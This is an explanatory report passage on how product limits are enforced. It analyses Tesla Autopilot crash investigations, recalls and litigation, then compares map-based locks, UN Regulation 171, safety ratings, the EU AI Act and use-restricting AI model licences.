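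The car driver's inattention was at least as important. The two drivers could have seen each other for about ten seconds before the crash. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to yield, together with the car driver's inattention. It listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it allowed such long inattention and use contrary to Tesla's guidance.

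In the very similar Delray Beach crash, a lorry again failed to yield, and neither Autopilot nor the driver braked. The five-mile stretch of road had about 34 junctions and private driveways, according to Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020). This time the NTSB explicitly named Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads as a contributing factor, along with NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check for such restrictions.

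At Mountain View, the car was on the kind of road the manual recommended. Autopilot steered it out of its lane and into the paved area between the main road and an exit ramp while the driver was probably playing a game on a phone. The NTSB blamed the system's limits, the driver's distraction and weak driver monitoring, and said nothing about road type. IndustryWeek's *US Officials Slam Tesla Over Inaction on Safety Upgrades* reports the NTSB's chair as saying that a fatal 2018 crash in California happened on a road not meant for Autopilot, which doesn't fit the agency's own findings.

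A lock based on road type would therefore have switched Autopilot off before two of the three crashes. The crashes might still have happened, since a distracted driver can hit a lorry without Autopilot. But few drivers ignore the road for minutes at a time without Autosteer, because the car would soon leave its lane.

Tesla changed the software four months after the Williston crash. Drivers got earlier warnings to hold the wheel, and repeated warnings disabled Autosteer for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. Road type affected the timing of the warnings, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

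### The argument over who chooses the road

In its 2017 report on the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended a built-in safeguard. It asked Tesla and five other makers of Level 2 cars to limit each system to the conditions it was designed for (H-17-41), and it asked NHTSA to develop a method for verifying that they had done so (H-17-38).

Tesla told the NTSB that such limits don't apply at Level 2 because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) quotes this and objects that SAE's taxonomy treats a Level 2 system as having a limited operational design domain (ODD). SAE's definitions don't settle the matter, though, because a system can have an ODD without its maker having to enforce it.

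There is a reasonable case for leaving the choice to the driver, who can see roadworks that aren't on the map or judge that a quiet divided road is safer today than a crowded freeway. A lock would also forbid some trips on which Autopilot would have worked well. NHTSA made a related point when it rejected H-17-38 in June 2020, writing that Level 2 systems inherently rely on an attentive driver to manage the conditions, which include speed, weather, light and traffic as well as road type (NHTSA, 2020).

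The NTSB had argued in its Williston report that an ODD is as important at Level 2 as at higher levels, since Level 2 systems have more limitations. It also noted that cars could already compare their route with the ODD. Tesla's cars used satellite positioning, map data and a camera that reads speed signs.

The two sides are partly discussing different tasks: choosing a road and watching it. A driver switching Autopilot on is presumably alert and can choose in a moment, but has to know the limit. Watching the road takes sustained attention, which people are poor at however well they know the manual. The Williston driver switched Autopilot on about six minutes before the crash, on a stretch of US-27A that had no divider. The NTSB concluded that he either didn't know the manual's guidance or ignored it.

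Tesla's argument holds only if drivers know that the choice is theirs. In its investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD) crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA has since questioned whether they know this.

NHTSA's practical objections to H-17-38 were that Level 2 systems vary widely and change with software updates, while federal safety standards must be objective and practicable. It added that a system locked to mapped roads won't switch on at a test track, which would make its other limits hard to test safely. It thought a single method for all systems and conditions might be impractical and was unlikely to change the available technology. These objections are a good argument against one test for everything, but a much weaker one against checking road type alone, which would have covered both lorry crashes.

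By February 2021 the NTSB had classified the responses as follows.

| Recommendation | Addressed to | Response | NTSB's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-17-38 | NHTSA | Impractical; asked the NTSB to close it | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-17-41 | Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo | Described the steps they were taking | Open, acceptable response |
| H-17-41 | Tesla | No formal reply | Open, unacceptable response |

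According to *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (Krisher, 2021), Tesla had put its argument to investigators but still hadn't formally answered in October 2021. The NTSB's online summary shows no closure for H-17-38. It lists a September 2024 closure beside H-17-41 and H-17-43. H-17-43 is a companion recommendation to two trade associations, and the closure may apply only to it, so the listing isn't evidence that Tesla eventually complied.

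### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

NHTSA was slow to find fault with Autopilot. It closed its first investigation in January 2017 after finding no trend that pointed to a safety defect. When it rejected H-17-38 in a 2020 letter, it saw no reason to open another. It opened a new investigation in August 2021, after 12 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked police and fire vehicles. In June 2022 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA22002, which eventually covered about two million cars.

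Investigators reviewed 956 crashes, reported up to August 2023, in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. The figures come from two 2024 NHTSA documents, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* and the closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls*.

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
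| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left its lane | 145 | 0 |
| Driver turned off Autosteer, apparently by accident, and left the lane | 111 | 0 |
| Excluded from the three groups | 489 | 16 |

The 13 fatal frontal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA excluded the 489 crashes mainly because the data were inadequate, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot wasn't fully engaged.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. It was visible for two to five seconds in 42 crashes and for less than two seconds in eight.

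Five seconds is usually enough. If a car is travelling at speed v toward a stationary obstacle that comes into view t seconds ahead, and it can brake at a, the driver has

t − v / 2a

seconds to react and still stop. At 70 mph (31 metres per second), with hard braking at 7 m/s², a five-second view leaves about 2.8 seconds to react. With a two-second view the result is negative, which means that even an instant reaction would only reduce the speed of the impact.

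In the 135 crashes for which NHTSA could reconstruct the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78 percent either didn't steer or steered less than a second before impact. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls didn't keep drivers attentive enough, and that drivers had crashed even while satisfying Tesla's checks on their engagement.

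A comparison with other Level 2 systems supported this conclusion. NHTSA called Tesla an outlier for combining weak checks on drivers with few restrictions on using the system. When a driver adjusted the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then turned Autosteer off. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer, then resumed lane centring automatically. Tesla's approach could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

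### Wrong road or inattentive driver

These figures are mainly evidence about whether drivers were paying attention. NHTSA published no breakdown of the 211 frontal crashes by road type, so it is unclear how many happened on roads outside the manual's limits. Two of its examples probably did. In March 2023 a Model Y hit a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina, and that July another hit a lorry turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia. But NHTSA cites both because an attentive driver could have seen the danger, so each would count as both inattention and use outside the limits.

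The 145 losses of grip are the clearest count of use outside a stated limit, because NHTSA describes low-traction conditions as outside Tesla's recommendations. But a driver may not notice a slippery patch until the car slides. Because the limit concerns the road surface, a lock based on road type wouldn't have helped in these cases.

A third problem, seen in the 111 accidental disengagements, is that drivers didn't know what the car was doing. A firm enough turn of the wheel switched Autosteer off but left the cruise control running, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override.

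Even a complete breakdown by road type wouldn't show whether Autopilot was more dangerous outside its intended roads, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles drivers covered there. Let c be the share of crashes outside the intended roads and m the share of Autopilot miles driven there. The crash rate outside, relative to the rate inside, is

(c / m) / ((1 − c) / (1 − m)).

Suppose 40 percent of crashes happened outside the stated limits. The crash rate per mile would be six times as high outside the limits as inside if drivers did 10 percent of their Autopilot miles outside, but the two rates would be equal if they did 40 percent of their miles there.

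The total number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla's cars send crash data only if they have a mobile signal and the antenna survives, and Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes for which the cars had sent Tesla no data. Most of the other makers it questioned have even less automatic reporting and rely mainly on customers to tell them about crashes, so comparing crash counts would make Tesla look worse than those makers. NHTSA says it didn't rely on such a comparison.

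The 82 percent figure also doesn't measure how often Autopilot drivers in general stop paying attention, because those who looked up in time mostly avoided a crash.

### The 2023 recall

Tesla filed recall 23V838 on 12 December 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA. The company acknowledged that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts.

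| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers don't realise that Autosteer is off | An optional setting under which a steering override turns off the cruise control as well |
| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs there |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | Closer monitoring just after activation |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns |
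| Warnings are hard to notice | Larger text, higher on the screen in some models |

The second item is the only one about road type, and it left the choice of road to the driver. Tesla could have made Autopilot unavailable off the highway, as the NTSB had recommended six years earlier, but it required drivers to pay more attention near junctions. That might help a driver notice a red light, but it would have been less useful at Delray Beach, where the lorry came out of a private driveway and the stop sign faced the lorry.

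NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or nearly 99 percent, had the update by January 2026. This figure doesn't show whether the update works.

NHTSA doubted that the recall remedy worked. On 25 April 2024, the day it closed EA22002, it opened a recall query, RQ24009, to examine the remedy. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) counted 20 crashes in updated cars, none with reported injuries. Nine were frontal, six involved a loss of grip and five followed an accidental override. When NHTSA's testers covered the driver-facing camera, they found no difference in when warnings began between the updated and older software. In cars already on the road, owners had to turn on the remedy's first change themselves and could turn it off while driving.

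A count of twenty crashes in four and a half months is not enough to determine whether the remedy reduced the crash rate. NHTSA asked Tesla for the data needed to determine this, including the miles driven with Autopilot on, both with and without the update. The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion, so the effect of the remedy, the largest attempt to change how people use Autopilot, remains unknown.

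### The Benavides verdict

A Miami jury has considered how to divide the blame for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, and bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

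In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports an award against the company of $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence more than supported it.

Tesla has appealed, and several groups filed briefs supporting it on 9 July 2026. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a coalition led by the Chamber opposes any legal duty to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court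 to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

The jury rejected the idea that a driver's responsibility removes all of the maker's. The verdict doesn't show how much of Tesla's 33 percent share of the responsibility was for allowing Autopilot on a road with intersections. If the appeal court accepts the Chamber's argument, makers may find it easier to defend leaving out a lock that their competitors also leave out.

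### The name and what drivers believe

In December 2025 the California DMV ruled that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" in its marketing was misleading. Tesla faced a suspension of its licence to sell cars in the state but avoided it. NHTSA had made a similar criticism in EA22002, noting that other makers mostly choose names with words such as "assist" or "team", which suggest that the driver still has a role. Hart had explained in 2017 that airline pilots know how much work an autopilot leaves them, but the public may take the name to mean that the car does everything.

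In January 2026 Tesla stopped offering Autopilot in the United States and Canada. New cars there still come with cruise control, but buyers who want automatic steering have to pay for FSD, which Tesla also offers for city streets. The dispute over highways now matters mainly for older cars, which still have Autopilot. The dispute over attention continues because FSD also depends on the driver to pay attention.

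Drivers of other companies' cars also misunderstand their systems. For *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2022) surveyed about 600 people who regularly used one of three Level 2 systems. Fifty-three percent of General Motors' Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, compared with 42 percent of Autopilot users and 12 percent of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist users.

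None of the three cars can drive itself. Super Cruise had the highest figure even though it works only on mapped highways, so restricting a system to certain roads evidently doesn't stop people from overestimating it. The restriction may even encourage them, if they assume that a car limited to certain roads can manage alone on them. A simpler explanation is that Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, while drivers using ProPILOT Assist are supposed to keep hold of it. The survey can't separate these explanations, because the three systems differ in many ways and attract different buyers. It also recorded what people said they were comfortable with, which may differ from what they do.

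## Whether limits can be enforced: design locks, law and licences

Drivers could use Autopilot on roads its manual advised against because nothing in the car stopped them. A maker can prevent this with a design lock, which keeps the product from working outside its limits. Without one, enforcement depends on laws that penalise misuse or licences that forbid it.

| Means | What it can check | Who acts | Main cost |
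|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | Conditions the product can measure, at every use | The maker, in advance | Blocks some uses that would have gone well |
| Law | Documents, records and evidence of harm, mostly afterwards | A regulator or court | Paperwork for everyone, including careful users |
| Licence | Whatever evidence of a breach the developer happens to get | The developer | Little to write, a lot to sue over |

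### Map-based locks in cars

General Motors (GM) restricts Super Cruise, its hands-free Level 2 system, to roads that it has mapped. According to an enthusiast site's guide, *How to fix Super Cruise unavailable no road information error*, the company records each road with precise satellite positioning, laser scans of the surface and camera readings of speed limits and curves, then loads the result into a dedicated module in the car. The car compares its position with this map and allows hands-free driving only on mapped roads. A green light on the steering wheel shows that the system is active, according to *Super Cruise*, a guide from GM's GMC brand.

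This kind of lock enforces whatever list of roads the maker draws up. GMC says the network covers more than 600,000 miles, including highways with no central divider. Ford allows hands-free driving only on highways with entrance and exit ramps.

GMC advises drivers not to use Super Cruise in rain, fog, ice or snow, or in tunnels and construction zones. The map can't show current weather, but other checks enforce part of this advice. OnStar's *Super Cruise*, from GM's connected-services business, lists visible lane markings and unobstructed sensors among the conditions for switching the system on, so snow that hides the markings should keep it off. Light rain on a well-marked road may not keep it off, in which case the driver has to apply the limit.

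Maps also go out of date. In the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash, the Ford's map gave a speed limit of 55 mph, but a work zone had lowered it to 45. The NTSB concluded that the camera should have been able to read the temporary signs, but the feature that would have slowed the car in response was evidently off. Maps don't show stopped cars either, and both fatal BlueCruise crashes happened on roads where the system was permitted.

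Map errors can also prevent a system from working on suitable roads. General Motors' service bulletin *Super Cruise Unavailable With “No Road Information” Message* (2026) describes cars in which Super Cruise fails to start on approved roads. According to the enthusiast site's guide, GM traced the problem to outdated software or faulty hardware in the map module.

### UN Regulation 171

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, sets rules for Level 2 systems in the countries that apply it. Manufacturers must declare each system's boundaries, the measurable or verifiable limits on where and when it is designed to assist. When the car detects that it is approaching a boundary, it must inform the driver with appropriate lead time. If the car detects that it has crossed one, the system must go into standby, notify the driver immediately and withdraw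 its help in a way the driver can control.

The duty to detect boundaries is weaker, because a system only has to "aim to" detect them. The regulation uses that wording for requirements that a system may not always be able to meet. If a system can't detect one of its declared boundaries, the manufacturer must convince the approval authority that this doesn't make the system unsafe. Weather limits can therefore remain instructions to the driver, as some of Super Cruise's do.

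The rules on speed are firmer. A system may not assist above the highest speed limit in the country, and drivers may not set a standing margin above the posted limit, whereas Ford's American cars allowed one of up to 20 mph. When the limit drops, the system must lower its maximum speed to match, although the manufacturer may let the driver reject the change.

Manufacturers of systems for highways must also declare the highest speed at which the car can avoid a stationary vehicle without the driver's help. They would therefore have to disclose a weakness like BlueCruise's above 65 mph before the car was approved.

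The system must achieve its declared performance in at least 90 percent of tests. The authority's own basic test is much shorter. It consists of two runs, with a third if one of them fails, and the car needs two successes. If the car succeeds with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, it passes with probability

p² (3 − 2p).

A car that succeeds in only 70 percent of runs would pass the test 78 percent of the time. The authority therefore has to rely on the manufacturer's evidence for the 90 percent figure, or ask for more runs.

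GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists an April proposal that would let systems stop prompting drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at up to 130 km/h on roads that resemble highways. The proposal would also clarify the requirements on detecting boundaries.

The United States has no equivalent regulation for Level 2 systems. NHTSA told the NTSB that it would use its enforcement powers if it found that a system hadn't performed as designed. The NTSB objected that this meant waiting for problems to occur.

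### What safeguard ratings measure

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, rates the safeguards in Level 2 systems. It rated one of the first 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). The counts below come from the system-by-system results in IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* and leave out three categories on how the driver and the system share control.

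| Category | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the driver's eyes and hands | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Attention reminders | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Emergency procedures | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Seat belt and other safety features | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Overall | 0 | 1 | 2 | 11 |

Two of these categories include locks. For a good rating on safety features, the system must not start if the driver is unbelted or automatic emergency braking is off. For a good rating on emergency procedures, if the driver stops paying attention, the system must slow the car within 35 seconds, call for help, and stay unavailable for the rest of the drive. Only Super Cruise met all of these requirements.

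Reminders alone don't keep drivers within the rules for long. In a study by Mueller and colleagues, cited by the NTSB, drivers using systems that require hands on the wheel got a first warning for taking their hands off every 3.2 miles on average.

Under the IIHS test protocol, *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024), testers record whether a system has a geofence, a lock based on location, but no rating category covers it. The ratings therefore aren't evidence for or against restricting a system to certain roads. BlueCruise, which has a geofence, got the same overall rating as Autopilot, which had none. The testers also drive in daylight and good weather on flat, straight roads, so the results don't show what the systems do when they reach a weather limit.

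### When a lock refuses useful help

The main objection to locks is that they also block uses that would have helped. A tired driver on a straight, well-marked highway that GM hasn't mapped can't use Super Cruise hands-free, even if it would work well there.

Drivers probably lose little safety when a car blocks partial automation. IIHS finds little evidence that it makes driving safer, and automatic emergency braking, which does have proven benefits, works without it. A maker can also restrict only the riskiest use. Ford, for example, limits hands-free driving to certain roads but allows its hands-on mode on most others. That leaves drivers with some help, but the NTSB warns that they may use the hands-on mode in unsuitable conditions.

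This reply doesn't apply to every tool. If software enforced the age limit on IDx-DR, the retinal screening program, a 21-year-old with diabetes might get no screening at all at a clinic without an eye specialist. The software could let a clinician override the lock in such cases and record the reason.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, attaches legal duties to a maker's statement of limits. Its strictest rules for narrow tools apply to "high-risk" systems. These include many safety components of regulated products, as well as systems for listed uses such as hiring. Cars are mostly exempt because they have their own approval laws.

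The duties start from a system's intended purpose, which is the use, context and conditions that its provider (usually the maker) specifies. Advertising counts as well as the instructions, so a provider can't safely set a narrow limit in the manual and advertise a wider use. The provider must also assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. It therefore can't excuse itself just by saying that the user ignored the manual.

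The provider must write instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that could create risks. A deployer, meaning anyone who uses the system other than for personal, non-professional purposes, must take technical and organisational measures to follow those instructions. This is stricter than the American approach to medical devices, which leaves doctors free to use devices off-label.

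A deployer who changes a system's purpose can also take on the maker's duties. For example, a shop that adapted Mitchell and colleagues' smile detector to measure customers' satisfaction would become the provider of a high-risk system. Detecting a smile doesn't count as emotion recognition under the Act, but inferring a person's feelings from the smile does, and emotion recognition is on the high-risk list. The original developer would normally have to help the shop comply, unless it had clearly specified, even in a one-line disclaimer, that the detector should not be turned into a high-risk system.

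Most of these duties have been postponed. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the start date from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for regulated products. On that timetable, the Act doesn't yet require deployers to follow instructions for high-risk systems, and its rule on changing a system's purpose doesn't yet apply. The Act's bans, however, have applied since February 2025. They cover most uses of AI to infer employees' emotions at work, so the shop could not lawfully use the detector to track its staff's moods.

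### Use-restricting licences

A developer who publishes a model can attach conditions to its licence. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) let people use, modify and share a model but forbid certain uses. In the version released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the forbidden uses include giving medical advice and interpreting medical results. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, must impose the same restrictions on the recipient.

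That licence also reserves the developer's right to restrict forbidden uses remotely. But someone who has downloaded the model can run it on a computer with no internet connection, where the developer can't switch it off or monitor its use. The developer is likely to learn of a breach only if the user advertises the product, an employee reports it or the output can be traced to the model.

Ordinary open-source licences are easier to enforce than licences that restrict how a model is used, because many breaches happen in public. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that the author of free model-railway software could use copyright law to enforce the conditions of its licence. The other side had distributed the disputed software, so the author could examine it. A clinic that used a restricted model to interpret scans would distribute nothing for the licensor to examine.

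The law is also less certain for models. It is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights, which are numbers set by training rather than written by a person. If it doesn't, the developer has to rely on a contract, which may not bind someone who got the weights from a third party.

There appears to be no public record of a court enforcing a RAIL restriction against a user. The licences may still have some effect, since companies with legal departments often check a model's terms before adopting it. Developers can also make copies easier to trace, as Google DeepMind does by including identifiers in AlphaFold 3's weights files. If a file leaks, the identifier could show whose copy it was, but not how anyone has used it.

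### Gatekeepers and copied files

A chemicals regulator is in a much stronger position to enforce limits because it can withhold what the user wants. A company that sends ECHA a toxicity prediction to avoid a laboratory test has to show that the chemical is inside the model's domain. If ECHA rejects the prediction, the company gains nothing from having used the model outside its limits.

Someone with a copied file gets the benefit without asking anyone, so enforcement depends on the threat of a penalty. If the user cares only about money, the threat works when

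chance of discovery × penalty > gain from the forbidden use.

Suppose a clinic with a turnover of €10 million could gain €50,000 by using a high-risk system against its instructions. The AI Act caps the fine for a company of that size at 3 percent of turnover, or €300,000. Once the duty to follow instructions applies, the maximum fine would deter the clinic only if the chance of discovery were above one in six. An authority that relied on complaints would probably struggle to detect violations that often.

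An organisation that reviews results or hosts a model can still miss some prohibited uses. A company could run several toxicity models and send ECHA only the most favourable prediction. Google DeepMind can enforce the list of permitted molecules on AlphaFold Server because every job runs on Google DeepMind's servers. Its ban on docking is harder to enforce because users would do the docking later on their own computers, where Google DeepMind can't check. Keeping a model on the developer's server also means that users must send their data there, which a hospital may be unable to do with patient records.
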